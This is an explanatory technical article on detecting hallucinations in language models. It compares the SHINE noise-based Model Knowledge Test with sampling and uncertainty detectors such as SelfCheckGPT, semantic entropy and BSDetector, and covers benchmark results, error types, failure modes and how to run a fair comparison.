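If the test flags an answer as fabricated, the first step is to search for the subject's name to see whether the subject exists and whether the user or the model misspelled it. If the subject exists, the model can answer again from a reliable source; otherwise it should decline to answer. A program should show a visible warning instead of silently deleting flagged answers, because if 5% of answers are fabricated, it would delete nearly three other answers for every fabricated one.

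After a **misaligned** verdict, it is worth asking again with different wording or an instruction to be factual. If the verdict came from SelfCheckGPT, several new answers already exist and can be compared without generating more. But the verdict doesn't guarantee that the model can produce the right answer. On SHINE's set of 318 trivia questions, Qwen 2.5 7B got 109 wrong in more than half of its attempts, so about a third of the wrong answers in the data came from questions it mostly could not answer. SHINE classified only about 1% of the wrong answers as fabricated and 78% as misaligned. The model had presumably heard of the subjects of most of these 109 questions and lacked only the particular fact. If the new answers keep disagreeing, the user should look the fact up.

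An **aligned** answer can still be false. Fabricated answers that the first stage misses also tend to be labelled aligned, because the model often repeats the same invention, which leaves SelfCheckGPT no disagreement to detect. In the 2024 version, 22% of the fabricated answers about invented things were labelled aligned and 1% misaligned. An aligned verdict can make an answer less urgent to check, but a medicine's dose or a legal deadline should still be checked.

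## How the test compares with sampling and uncertainty measures

SHINE sends its unclear cases to SelfCheckGPT, which is also one of its main rivals. Lee and colleagues compared the complete detector with SelfCheckGPT, BSDetector and five uncertainty-based detectors, none of which disturbs the subject's name. Most measure how much a model's answers vary or the probability the model assigns to its own words.

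### How the rivals score an answer

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, asks the model the same question several more times with random sampling, then compares each sentence of the original answer with each new answer. In one version, a language model judges whether the new answer supports the sentence. A yes counts as 0, a no as 1 and an unclear reply as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average. If seven of ten new answers support the sentence about the pika's rocky habitat and three do not, the sentence scores 0.3. Other versions measure text similarity instead. For example, *Probabilistic Distances-Based Hallucination Detection in LLMs with RAG* (Oblovatny, Kuleshova and colleagues, 2025) uses SelfCheckGPT with BERTScore and 20 new answers.

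Semantic entropy, from work by Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues in 2024, also starts with several samples but sorts them into groups by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each one implies the other. If p_c is the share of samples in group c, the score is

SE = −Σ p_c · ln p_c.

If ten samples are grouped by meaning into sets of five, three and two, their entropy is about 1.03 nats. The score is 0 if all ten mean the same thing and 2.30 if all ten differ. Some versions weight each sample by its probability instead of counting all samples equally. The basic version gives each question a single score, so a right and a wrong answer to the same question get the same value.

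Likelihood measures need no new samples. The mean negative log-likelihood of an answer with N tokens is

NLL = −(1/N) · Σ ln P_i(t_i),

where P_i(t_i) is the probability the model gave to the token that is actually in the answer. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.34 nats. Perplexity is the exponential of this number and ranks answers in the same order. Token entropy uses the whole distribution at each position:

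H_i = −Σ P_i(t) · ln P_i(t).

Entropy and negative log-likelihood can disagree. If three possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.64 nats whichever one appears in the answer, but the negative log-likelihood is 0.22 for the first token and 2.30 for either of the others. An unexpected token therefore raises the negative log-likelihood but not the entropy at that position. Both measures are computed from a single distribution, whereas the KL divergence in SHINE compares two.

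The other two uncertainty-based detectors refine these ideas. The Hallucination Score focuses on key words and carries uncertainty forward from earlier words. MARS gives more weight to the words that matter most to the meaning, and Lee and colleagues combined it with semantic entropy.

BSDetector, which Chen and Mueller described in 2024, measures how well several new answers agree with the original, then asks the model whether the original is correct, incorrect or uncertain. The confidence score is a weighted average of the two results, C = β · O + (1 − β) · S, where O is the agreement and S is the model's rating of its own answer. A low score means the original answer may be unreliable.

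### Why agreement can mislead

Llama 2 13B Chat answered that the invented country of Spuz Shijan is a dictatorship. Suppose ten more samples all give the same answer, the model assigns "dictatorship" a probability of 0.95, and it replies "not sure" when asked whether the answer is correct.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | Ten of ten samples support the answer | 0, no warning |
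| Semantic entropy | One group, −1 · ln 1 | 0, no warning |
| Likelihood of "dictatorship" | −ln 0.95 | 0.05 nats, no warning |
| BSDetector, with β = 0.7 | 0.7 · 1 + 0.3 · 0.5 | 0.85, probably no warning |
| Model Knowledge Test | Noise on the name barely changes the predictions | Near 0 nats, fabricated |

If a model gives an answer with probability p, the chance that ten new samples all repeat it is p¹⁰, which is about 60% for p = 0.95 and 0.6% for p = 0.6. Agreement between samples therefore reflects how probable an answer is, but not why it is probable. A model may favour "dictatorship" because it has read about the country, or because a question about government has only a few likely answers. Adding noise to the country's name is a way to tell these cases apart. Samples can differ more when a question has more possible answers, such as a request for a director's films.

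Repeated errors are also common on questions about real things. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models trivia and science questions and drew 15 extra samples for each wrong answer. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 samples had the same meaning as the original. Semantic entropy separated other errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but its AUROC for self-consistent errors was only 0.36 to 0.54. Part of this gap follows from the definition, because self-consistent errors have almost no entropy, while some correct answers vary a little. But the AUROC of token probability, which does not compare samples, also fell, from between 0.65 and 0.86 to between 0.46 and 0.63. Larger models made fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

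*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser definition, counting an error as repeated if at least two of three samples agree. By this definition, 59% to 77% of Qwen2.5 7B's errors were repeated, depending on the dataset, as were 62% to 67% of Llama 3.1 8B's. Disagreement between samples detected repeated errors with an AUROC of only 0.34 to 0.55, compared with 0.80 to 0.96 for other errors. Darshan and colleagues point out that this comparison is circular, because agreement is used both to define the groups and to calculate the score. When they measured variation in other ways, the gap in AUROC shrank from 0.35–0.46 to 0.08–0.29, but it remained in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

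In one example, a model answered three times that Masahito Noto, a footballer, plays baseball. The noise test might miss this error too. A model that knows nothing about Noto could guess from his name that he is Japanese, and therefore more likely to play baseball. Noise would hide that clue.

### The questions and their labels

The questions about real and invented things come from NEC ("non-existent concepts"), a part of Liu, Wang and colleagues' benchmark. NEC has 2,073 questions about real things and 2,078 about invented ones, covering foods, sports, countries, animals, medicines and general concepts.

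For questions about real things, Lee and colleagues started with the 1,369 whose subject has a Wikipedia article. They kept a question if a Llama 3 model judged that the article supported at least eight of ten sampled answers. This left 359 questions for Llama 2, about a quarter, and 476 for Mistral. For each question, they used one of the supported answers as the aligned example.

This selection removes subjects that the model has only partly learned, which are probably the hardest for every detector. It also favours sampling-based detectors on aligned text, because Lee and colleagues chose these questions partly for their consistent answers.

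The misaligned answers, which the model gave when asked to contradict its aligned ones, are easy for SelfCheckGPT to catch. If a misaligned answer places the pika on the Great Plains, the model will mostly place it in the mountains when sampled again. A mistake the model makes on its own may recur in the new samples, which would make it harder for SelfCheckGPT to detect.

The biographies cover people the model knows well and little-known people who are given a wrong job, such as "the publisher Ra Jong-yil". For each aligned biography, Lee and colleagues generated ten biographies, split them into individual facts, checked the facts against Wikipedia and had the model write a new text from the correct ones. For misaligned biographies, they first made half of the facts false. The set for Llama 2 contains 109 aligned, 109 misaligned and 129 fabricated biographies. The model may still know a little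 about the people in the fabricated biographies.

### Results on real and invented subjects

The models in these tests date from 2023 and 2024. Each detector had to sort answers into faithful and hallucinated, and calling a misaligned answer fabricated counted as correct. The mean gives equal weight to aligned, misaligned and fabricated answers. These are the percentages on NEC:

| Detector | Aligned accepted (Llama 2) | Misaligned flagged (Llama 2) | Fabricated flagged (Llama 2) | Mean, Llama 2 | Mean, Llama 3 | Mean, Mistral |
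|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHINE | 73.40 | 86.47 | 91.21 | 83.69 | 82.04 | 83.13 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 86.70 | 86.47 | 17.58 | 63.58 | 68.14 | 71.09 |
| BSDetector | 85.64 | 82.35 | 62.09 | 76.69 | 81.88 | 82.85 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 82.98 | 90.59 | 21.43 | 65.00 | 71.41 | 74.14 |
| Token entropy | 67.55 | 72.94 | 34.62 | 58.37 | 76.57 | 65.01 |
| Hallucination Score | 93.62 | 37.65 | 13.19 | 48.15 | 67.39 | 63.21 |
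| Semantic entropy | 39.89 | 97.65 | 64.84 | 67.46 | 60.50 | 64.32 |
| MARS with semantic entropy | 39.89 | 97.65 | 64.84 | 67.46 | 60.07 | 59.75 |

For Llama 2, SHINE caught 166 of 182 fabricated answers and SelfCheckGPT caught 32. But SHINE wrongly flagged 50 of 188 aligned answers, twice as many as SelfCheckGPT. The two caught the same share of misaligned answers, probably because SHINE passed most of its second-stage cases to SelfCheckGPT.

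At these cut-offs, SHINE makes fewer mistakes than SelfCheckGPT only if there are more than about 18 fabricated answers for every 100 aligned ones. The benchmark has roughly equal numbers of each. If 80% of answers were aligned, 15% misaligned and 5% fabricated, SHINE would be right about 76% of the time and SelfCheckGPT about 83%. SHINE could still be the better choice if a missed fabrication is much worse than a false alarm.

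BSDetector is a closer competitor. SHINE's accuracy is 7 points higher for Llama 2, but only 0.16 points higher for Llama 3 and 0.28 for Mistral. The Llama 3 lead is less than one answer in a test set of 546, and far smaller than the standard error of about 1.6 points for an accuracy near 82%. Despite their similar accuracy for Llama 3, SHINE caught more fabricated answers than BSDetector (94% against 81%) and accepted fewer aligned ones (73% against 86%). Different cut-offs might account for much of this difference.

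Models evidently sometimes repeat a made-up answer across samples and sometimes vary it. Lee and colleagues attribute SelfCheckGPT's misses to repetition, while Liew and colleagues assume that a model without knowledge of a subject gives varied answers. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because semantic entropy flagged 65% of fabricated answers for Llama 2, 72% for Llama 3 and 84% for Mistral. Those rates would hardly be possible if the samples nearly always agreed. Semantic entropy was indiscriminate for Llama 2, where it also flagged 60% of aligned answers, but for Mistral it flagged only 27% of them.

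SelfCheckGPT's cut-off may also have contributed. The same cut-off applied to both planted contradictions, which conflict with most new samples, and inventions, which conflict with fewer. A lower cut-off would have caught more inventions but also raised more false alarms.

Implementation details also affect detection rates. In the 2024 version of the SHINE work, semantic entropy caught 15.92% of Llama 2's fabricated answers on NEC, compared with 64.84% in the later version. SelfCheckGPT's rate rose from 6.23% to 17.58%. Both versions used the same model and question source, so neither detector has a fixed detection rate.

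SHINE's lead is clearer on biographies. Its mean accuracy was 91% for Llama 2, 91% for Llama 3 and 95% for Mistral, which is 12, 10 and 6 points above the best other method for each model. However, the test set is small. Llama 2 has 55 aligned biographies, so one biography changes the rate for that class by 1.8 points.

The model also produced the two kinds of biography differently. Fabricated biographies are its direct answers, whereas aligned ones are rewritten from a list of facts. The aligned ones therefore probably look less natural as answers to the question, which would explain why negative log-likelihood caught none of Llama 2's fabricated biographies and only about 6% of those from the other two models. A detector could pick up this difference instead of the model's knowledge, and it is unclear whether that helped or hurt SHINE.

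### What the noise test adds

The 2024 version gives the cleanest estimate of the test's effect, because Lee and colleagues ran SelfCheckGPT with and without the Model Knowledge Test. On NEC, adding the test raised the share of fabricated answers caught from 6.23% to 77.85%, but lowered the share of aligned answers accepted from 97.92% to 92.39%. Mean accuracy rose from 63% to 84% on NEC and from 85% to 95% on biographies. The Hallucination Score also improved with the test, from 55% to 74% on NEC.

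In the later version, the noise test again caught most of the fabricated answers. It flagged 88% of Llama 2's by itself, and the second stage added only about 2 points. In the same three-way test, the noise test wrongly flagged 13% of aligned answers and the second stage another 11%, so each stage caused about half of the false alarms.

Lee and colleagues also compared the Model Knowledge Score alone with the other detectors, and it had the highest AUROC for separating fabricated answers from the rest, for all three models and on both datasets. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the other detectors were also meant to flag misaligned answers. But the Model Knowledge Score still had the highest AUROC when Lee and colleagues left out misaligned answers, and this result does not depend on a choice of cut-off. It is the strongest evidence that the first stage does something the other detectors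 do not.

The HaluEval results can't be used to judge the noise test for fabrication, the Model Knowledge Test, because Lee and colleagues skipped it on this benchmark, where the prompt supplies the facts. HaluEval has 10,000 questions, each with relevant background text, one faithful answer and one hallucinated answer. SHINE scored about 1 to 6 points higher than BSDetector, the next-best method, across four models, and this lead came from the Alignment Test and SelfCheckGPT.

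On HaluEval, the basic form of semantic entropy would give the faithful and hallucinated answers to a question the same score. The version in these experiments flagged 23% of faithful answers and 81% of hallucinated ones for Llama 2, so it must have taken the answer itself into account. Anyone repeating the comparison needs to decide how the score should account for the answer.

TriviaQA is closer to ordinary use. Lee and colleagues asked each model 318 questions, ten times each, and checked the answers against a list of correct ones. When more than half the answers to a question were wrong, they kept one wrong answer. Otherwise they kept one right and one wrong, and if all ten were right they had the model invent a wrong one. The labels don't separate misaligned from fabricated text, so the researchers could not fit a cut-off for the Model Knowledge Test and used one from the other datasets.

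| Model | Hallucinated answers flagged as fabricated | Mean accuracy, SHINE | Mean accuracy, SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 9.88% | 93.20% | 92.74% |
| Llama 3 | 3.77% | 87.34% | 87.15% |
| Mistral | 5.03% | 89.51% | 89.14% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.26% | 85.81% | 85.18% |

The noise test rarely flagged answers to the trivia questions, and the complete detector, SHINE, beat SelfCheckGPT by less than one point for every model. For Llama 2, the noise test flagged 16 of 162 hallucinated answers. SHINE caught only four more hallucinations than SelfCheckGPT and raised two more false alarms, so SelfCheckGPT would probably have caught most of the 16 on its own. Most trivia questions concern familiar subjects, so the low rates don't necessarily mean that the noise test failed.

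When asked which tennis world number one was the daughter of Melanie Molitor, Llama 2 answered "Serena Williams" ten times out of ten, apparently guessing a famous player from the rest of the question. The correct answer is Martina Hingis, whom Molitor also coached. Every other detector accepted Llama 2's answer, but SHINE classified it as fabricated because the Model Knowledge Score was 0.0369 nats, far below the cut-off of about 1. The example shows that the test can work on a real but obscure person, although it is a single case that Lee and colleagues selected.

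Qwen 2.5 7B is missing from the NEC and biography results because it refused most of the unanswerable questions, leaving too few fabricated answers to study. As more models learn to refuse such questions, invented names like Hornoda become less useful for comparing detectors.

### Labels and answer length

A detector's measured accuracy also depends on how answers are labeled right or wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) examines a common shortcut, ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with a reference. An answer with too little overlap counts as a hallucination, even if it is a correct paraphrase or a longer sentence that contains the right name.

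They had three people grade each of 200 answers and compared the grades with those from ROUGE-L and GPT-4o mini. Both methods found 96% of the hallucinations, but only 40% of the answers ROUGE-L flagged were hallucinations, compared with 74% for GPT-4o mini. They deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so both methods probably do better on ordinary answers.

Judging answers with GPT-4o mini instead of word overlap changed how well several detectors appeared to work. For Mistral 7B on a set of real Google queries, the AUROC of perplexity fell from 0.852 to 0.584. That is a drop of 31% from the starting value, though Janiak and colleagues describe it as 45.9%. Semantic entropy fell less on the same data, from 0.836 to 0.729.

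Answer length alone detected wrong answers surprisingly well, because wrong answers tended to be longer. For Llama 3.1 8B, when the prompt included a few sample answers, the spread in length across ten samples gave a mean AUROC of 0.751 over three datasets, compared with 0.773 for semantic entropy. For Mistral, average length reached 0.713 and semantic entropy 0.732. Some complicated detectors may therefore mostly be measuring length.

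SHINE's NEC labels come from a model that reads Wikipedia, so the criticism of word overlap does not apply to them, but the criticism about length might. The sampled answers about invented things are sometimes much shorter than those about real ones. Shorter answers tend to get higher Model Knowledge Scores, which would hurt SHINE's results in those cases, but only a comparison with length as a baseline could show whether the criticism applies.

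### Newer detectors that need one answer

Recent work has produced many detectors that need no extra samples. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, start from the entropy of each token. Let h̄ be the average entropy in an answer, h_max the largest, and F(x) the share of tokens in a reference set with an entropy of x or less. Their Calibrated Entropy Score is

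CES = √( F(h̄) · F(h_max) ).

If the average is higher than 70% of the reference values and the maximum is higher than 98% of them, the score is about 0.83. The maximum detects a single very uncertain word in an otherwise confident answer.

Villani and colleagues compared this score with 16 other methods on ten models and eight datasets. It beat SelfCheckGPT in 80% of the model and dataset combinations and semantic entropy in 72%, although the differences were often small. For Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, the score's AUROC was 0.719, compared with 0.709 for SelfCheckGPT, 0.703 for semantic entropy and 0.727 for plain perplexity. For GPT-4o mini on the same dataset, its AUROC was 0.636, while SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy were both near 0.55. The researchers built the reference set from the same answers they tested, which may slightly inflate the score's measured performance. They acknowledge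 that it cannot detect hallucinations the model gives with high confidence.

Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty (2025), in *HIDE and Seek*, start from an assumption closer to SHINE's, that a hallucinated answer is less closely tied to the question. They measure the statistical dependence between the model's internal vectors for key words in the question and those for key words in the answer. Their detector, HIDE, needs no training and no noise. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, it reached an AUROC of 0.80 on SQuAD and 0.79 on a set of Google queries. On TriviaQA it scored only 0.62, while comparing the wording of five samples scored 0.81. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest that very short answers contain too little text for their measure to work well. Their labels also rely on sentence similarity and word overlap, so the warning from Janiak and colleagues applies.

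Several other detectors use a model's internal vectors. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) measures the vectors' distance from the model's decision boundary. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) compares the vectors of the question and answer, using less than 2% of the computation needed to generate the answer, but it uses training data to select layers and neurons. Oblovatny and colleagues studied answers based on supplied documents and expected hallucinated answers to be further from the prompt. For Mistral 7B, their detector had AUROCs of 0.69, 0.60 and 0.93 on three datasets, compared with 0.54, 0.51 and 0.70 for semantic entropy. The largest token entropy, a much simpler measure, came within 0.01 of their detector's AUROC on the first two datasets.

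Detectors trained on labelled answers often score higher, but only on the kinds of questions they were trained on. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, trained small classifiers on the internal vectors of Qwen3 models and reached an AUROC of 0.868 on TriviaQA with the 32B model. With Gemma 3 12B, classifiers trained on two datasets and tested on a third reached an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.63. This was a demanding test, since the three datasets covered trivia, arithmetic and medicine.

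For errors that a model keeps repeating, a second model may help more than a more sophisticated score. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B kept repeating an error. Combining classifiers trained on the internal vectors of two models detected such repeated errors with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93. Someone without access to those vectors could still ask a different model the same question and compare the answers.

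### Access and running time

The detectors differ in what they need from the model and in how much work they do after the answer exists:

| Detector | Access to the model | New answers | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHINE | Embeddings, attention and full token probabilities | None for the noise tests, several for unclear cases | Under 2 seconds for the Alignment Test, about 60 more for an unclear case |
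| SelfCheckGPT | Text only | Several | 60.44 seconds per NEC answer |
| Semantic entropy | Text, plus token probabilities in some versions | Several | 490 to 622 seconds per biography |
| BSDetector | Text only | Several, plus questions about the original answer | Grows with the number of samples |
| Likelihood and token entropy | Token probabilities | None | At most one pass over the answer |
| Calibrated Entropy Score | Token probabilities and a reference set | None | At most one pass over the answer |
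| HIDE | Internal vectors | None | About half that of methods with five samples |

The times for SHINE and SelfCheckGPT come from Llama 2 on an Nvidia A10G graphics card. The times for semantic entropy cover three models and much longer texts, so semantic entropy is not necessarily ten times slower than SelfCheckGPT. Faster hardware and software can also reduce these times considerably. Chatterjee and colleagues' detector took about 3.4 seconds per question with five samples, though they used a smaller model and a faster card.

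Customers of commercial models can use only the detectors that work from text or token probabilities, so the access column usually determines their choice.

### How to run a fair comparison

A fair comparison would start with errors models make without being told to. A tester could collect questions about well-known, obscure and invented subjects, take one ordinary answer to each from a current model, and keep the questions the model gets right only some of the time. Janiak and colleagues counted refusals as hallucinations, but refusals need their own category because a model that declines to describe the Hornoda has responded correctly.

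People should then check the labels against sources. A model can grade the answers first if people review a random sample and every doubtful case. For each wrong answer, they should also record whether the tested model has any information about the subject, since the noise test is meant to detect only errors about subjects on which it has none.

Equal computing effort is harder to define. SHINE's ten noisy passes take about as much arithmetic as ten new answers, so a sampling-based detector should get ten samples in a comparison based on arithmetic and fewer in one based on waiting time. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026), which describes another detector based on internal vectors, reports memory, extra parameters, arithmetic operations and delay separately. Reporting all four for every detector would let readers choose the measure that matters to them.

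Each detector also needs a suitable cut-off. On HaluEval, negative log-likelihood classified only 32% of Llama 3's answers correctly, although guessing would have given 50%. Reversing every classification would have raised the figure to 68%, so the baseline was evidently not set up well. Comparing detectors at the same false-alarm rate would avoid much of this problem. The differences between detectors should be reported with confidence intervals. Halving the standard error of 1.6 points on NEC would take about four times as many answers.

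The most important missing baseline for SHINE is the likelihood of the name itself. SHINE already computes a version of this likelihood, called u in the program given earlier, to reduce the noise for unlikely names. A tester can rank answers by u alone, without adding noise, and calculate the AUROC. This baseline could do well on NEC because many of the invented names may be identifiable by their spelling. If it matches the Model Knowledge Score, the noise adds little on that benchmark.

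Running both tests would be worthwhile if the noise test catches many fabricated answers that the samples agree on, even if semantic entropy has the higher AUROC overall. To check this, a tester could set both to the same false-alarm rate and count the fabricated answers that only one of them catches.

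## Where the test fails and how to notice

The Model Knowledge Test passes false answers that depend strongly on the subject's name and flags true answers that depend on it only weakly. Researchers have measured few of these failures in SHINE. Most follow from how the score works or from results with related detectors.

| Situation | Likely effect on the Model Knowledge Score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
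| False belief about a known subject | High, so the false answer passes | Expected |
| Invented name that hints at a meaning | Higher than for other invented names | Expected |
| Arithmetic and multi-step reasoning | High for right and wrong answers alike | Expected; a related detector does worse here |
| No name in the question | Zero, or driven by generic words | Follows from the procedure |
| Rare but true fact | Low, so the true answer looks fabricated | False alarms measured; their link to rarity expected |
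| Long answer | Low for later words | Measured in one example |
| Supplied document | Low, even for correct answers | Expected |
| Refusal | Low, so a correct refusal looks fabricated | Expected |
| Written reasoning before the answer | Low for the final answer | Expected; other detectors do worse here |

### False answers that depend on the name

A false answer that a model has learned can depend on a name in the question as much as a true one does. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model saying the Earth is closest to the Sun "during the summer", although it is closest in early January. If the model has learned this mistake firmly, noise on "the Earth" and "the Sun" hides what the question is about and makes "summer" less likely, so the score is high. The Alignment Test would probably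 classify the answer as aligned, because the answer matches what the model learned.

The test misses a wrong answer that the model gives consistently, because the score is high, the model is confident and new samples repeat the answer. Finding the error requires checking the answer against an outside source. The same applies to facts that have changed since training, such as who holds an office. Lee and colleagues warn that a model's knowledge may be outdated.

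A made-up answer about an invented name can also pass the test if the name contains a hint. Llama 2's equipment list for the invented sport of "Cycloling" starts with a stationary bike, presumably because the name looks like "cycling". Noise on the name hides the hint, so the prediction of "bike" should change even though the model has no information about the sport. This failure shows up as a large divergence at "bike" and small ones at "balance board" and "headset". A tester can replace the name with an invented one that has no such hint and see whether the bike disappears from the answer. On the questions about real and invented things, the Model Knowledge Test missed 12% of Llama 2's fabricated answers, 15% of Llama 3's and 17% of Mistral's, but Lee and colleagues don't report how many of those involved suggestive names.

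### Strong dependence in right and wrong answers

Tong and colleagues, in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, tested whether wrong answers depend less on the words of the question than correct ones do. They used ScientistQA, a benchmark in which the model reads a description of a scientist and chooses between two names. They kept only questions for which a separate test indicated that Llama 3.1 8B had learned the relevant facts. They hid one keyword at a time, such as an award or a university, by replacing its embeddings with the model's average embedding, and measured how far this shifted the model's preference between the two names.

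Hiding the keywords shifted the preference by an average of 0.453 log-probability per token for 454 wrong answers and 0.500 for 612 correct ones. Hiding an unrelated phrase of the same length shifted it by only 0.037 for wrong answers and about 0 for correct ones. Keywords have a large effect, but it is about the same for right and wrong answers, so its size can't identify an error. This doesn't contradict SHINE's first stage, which only tests whether the model knows the subject.

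Tong and colleagues explain such errors as a competition between associations. One question asks for a musician who is associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with the All-Stars. Rod Stewart fits and Eric Clapton doesn't, yet the model chose Clapton, possibly because it associates him more strongly with the record label. If k_r is the association that leads to the right answer, k_w the one that leads to the wrong answer and x the question, their model is

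P(right) / P(wrong) ∝ [ π(k_r) / π(k_w) ] · [ P(x | k_r) / P(x | k_w) ].

Here π is how common each association was in training, and P(x | k) is how well the question's wording fits it. Suppose the wrong association was four times as common, and the wording favours the right one by three to one. If the constant is 1, the odds of the right answer are ¼ × 3 = 0.75, so the model picks the wrong answer slightly more often. The formula assumes that the model has learned both facts and that training frequencies carry over to how it interprets a question.

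To test the role of frequency, Tong and colleagues invented 50 pairs of people and trained three small models on sentences that linked them to institutions. When both people in a pair appeared equally often with an institution, mentioning that institution hardly affected the model's choice between them. When the frequencies were most unequal, the shift was 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 3B, 0.06 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.56 for Ministral 3 3B. The direction was the same in all three models, but the size varied a lot.

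A further experiment shows why the direction of an effect matters. In 91 questions that the model had got wrong, one keyword supported the right name and another supported the wrong one. Tong and colleagues hid one or both and sampled new answers:

| Hidden part of the question | New answers with the right name |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.9% |
| Keyword supporting the wrong name | 52.4% |
| Keyword supporting the right name | 15.4% |
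| Both keywords | 25.9% |
| Two unrelated phrases of equal length | 27.7% |

The Model Knowledge Test can't tell a keyword that misled the model from one that helped it. SHINE adds noise to all the entities at once, which most resembles hiding both keywords, and the KL divergence measures only how much the output changes, not whether it improves.

### Removing keywords in two stages

Tong and colleagues built a detector that uses the direction as well as the size of each effect. It compares the model's answer with one alternative answer:

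1. It divides the question into two-word spans, hides each in turn and measures how much the model's preference for its own answer changes.
2. It deletes the most influential span from the text.
3. It repeats the first step on what remains.

If the original answer was wrong, deleting the misleading keyword may bring out the right answer, which then depends on a different keyword. Deleting the keyword behind a right answer tends to leave the top candidates nearly tied. In one wrong answer, Peter Higgs led Stephen Hawking by 0.67, and removing "received an honorary doctorate" put Hawking ahead by 0.33. In a correct answer about Shinya Yamanaka, removing the phrase about one of his awards cut his lead from 1.63 to 0.01.

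The detector turns each answer into 127 numbers, 47 from these scores and their changes and 80 from the model's internal vectors. A logistic regression trained on labelled answers then estimates whether the answer is correct. The method is therefore not zero-resource. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Questions | Keyword removal | SelfCheckGPT | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistQA, facts known to the model | 0.910 | 0.593 | 0.518 |
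| ScientistQA, all questions | 0.794 | 0.580 | 0.528 |
| TriviaQA | 0.949 | 0.747 | 0.708 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 0.919 | 0.765 | 0.752 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 0.747 | 0.790 | 0.503 |

Some of these results are better than a user would get in practice because the test uses an alternative answer. On TriviaQA, one of the two candidates is always the right answer, which a real user wouldn't have. Without an alternative, the AUROC was 0.866 on ScientistQA questions with known facts, 0.896 on TriviaQA and 0.754 on GSM8K.

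Hiding keywords also accounts for little of the headline score of 0.910. Internal vectors recorded without hiding anything scored 0.894 on the same questions, and adding the changes caused by hiding keywords raised the score by only 0.016. The gain was larger for Qwen 2.5 7B, from 0.762 to 0.853. It was also larger, at 0.04 to 0.20 depending on the model, when Tong and colleagues trained the detector on scientists and tested it on athletes, musicians and buildings. Hiding keywords seems to help most when the detector can't rely on patterns specific to its training topics.

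### Four types of error

Tong and colleagues also sorted wrong answers by cause. For ScientistQA and TriviaQA, they estimated the probability that the model prefers the right answer when asked about the underlying fact more directly, then sampled six new answers to the original question. For GSM8K and DROP, instead of estimating that probability, they had the model try a simplified version of the problem six times. The last four columns give each cause's share of the errors.

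| Type of error | Rule for ScientistQA and TriviaQA | ScientistQA, all | TriviaQA | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong knowledge | Probability below 0.25 | 5% | 48% | 7% | 9% |
| Knowledge deficit | Probability from 0.25 to 0.75 | 43% | 37% | 21% | 24% |
| Context distraction | Above 0.75, and 5 or 6 of 6 new answers wrong | 35% | 11% | 47% | 57% |
| Unstable inference | Above 0.75, and 2 to 4 of 6 new answers wrong | 15% | 2% | 20% | 10% |

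Wrong knowledge, the false belief described earlier, accounts for nearly half of the trivia errors, and SHINE would probably not flag most of them. A knowledge deficit can mean that the model has no information about the subject, or that it is missing just one fact. The Model Knowledge Test is designed only for the first case, which may be why it classified so few wrong trivia answers as fabricated. In the other two types, the model has the fact but fails to use it, so SHINE should classify the answer as misaligned.

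The types suggest different detectors. Sampling works best for unstable inference, because the answers vary, while wrong knowledge has to be checked against an outside source. But sorting responses into these types requires the correct answer, so a user can't do it for a new response. Tong and colleagues caution that the shares aren't strictly comparable between benchmarks, because each benchmark had its own test of what the model knows.

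### Arithmetic and questions without a central name

Suppose a shop has 23 apples and sells 7, and the model says that 17 are left. The wrong answer depends on the two numbers just as the right answer, 16, would. SpaCy usually treats numbers as named entities, so SHINE would add noise to both, and the predictions would change whether the answer was right or wrong. Right and wrong answers therefore get similarly high scores. A tester can confirm this on a hundred problems with known solutions, where the score's AUROC for detecting wrong answers should be close to 0.5. Redoing the calculation with a program is a better test of any single answer.

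Longer problems add errors that carry into later steps. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and reports, describes a solution that gives the remainder of 1,024 divided by 33 as 29 instead of 1 and reuses such errors in later multiplications. The final answer agrees with the faulty working. Adding noise to the numbers in the question would not show which step was wrong.

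Lee and colleagues list arithmetic and reasoning questions as outside SHINE's scope and give no results for them. The nearest evidence is for keyword removal, where GSM8K was the only one of five results in which SelfCheckGPT did better than keyword removal. Tong and colleagues suggest that errors in arithmetic are spread over many steps instead of coming from one keyword. Combining keyword removal with SelfCheckGPT raised the AUROC to 0.821.

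EPGS seems to contradict this, with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.97 on SVAMP, a set of elementary word problems. However, its score also reflects how confident the model was before the noise was added. Liew and colleagues warn that EPGS is poorly suited to abstract reasoning, creative writing and code, because it looks for a name in the answer.

A question may also contain no usable entity. In "Why do we dream?", spaCy should find only the pronoun "we", which SHINE leaves out. The noisy and clean passes are then identical, so the score is exactly zero and the test labels even a good answer as fabricated. A program may also crash, because the attention formula has no maximum to divide by. With "How should I word an apology to a neighbour?", the noise falls on generic phrases, so the score is weak evidence about any particular subject. Printing the list of entities reveals both problems, and a program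 should skip the test when the list contains no specific name.

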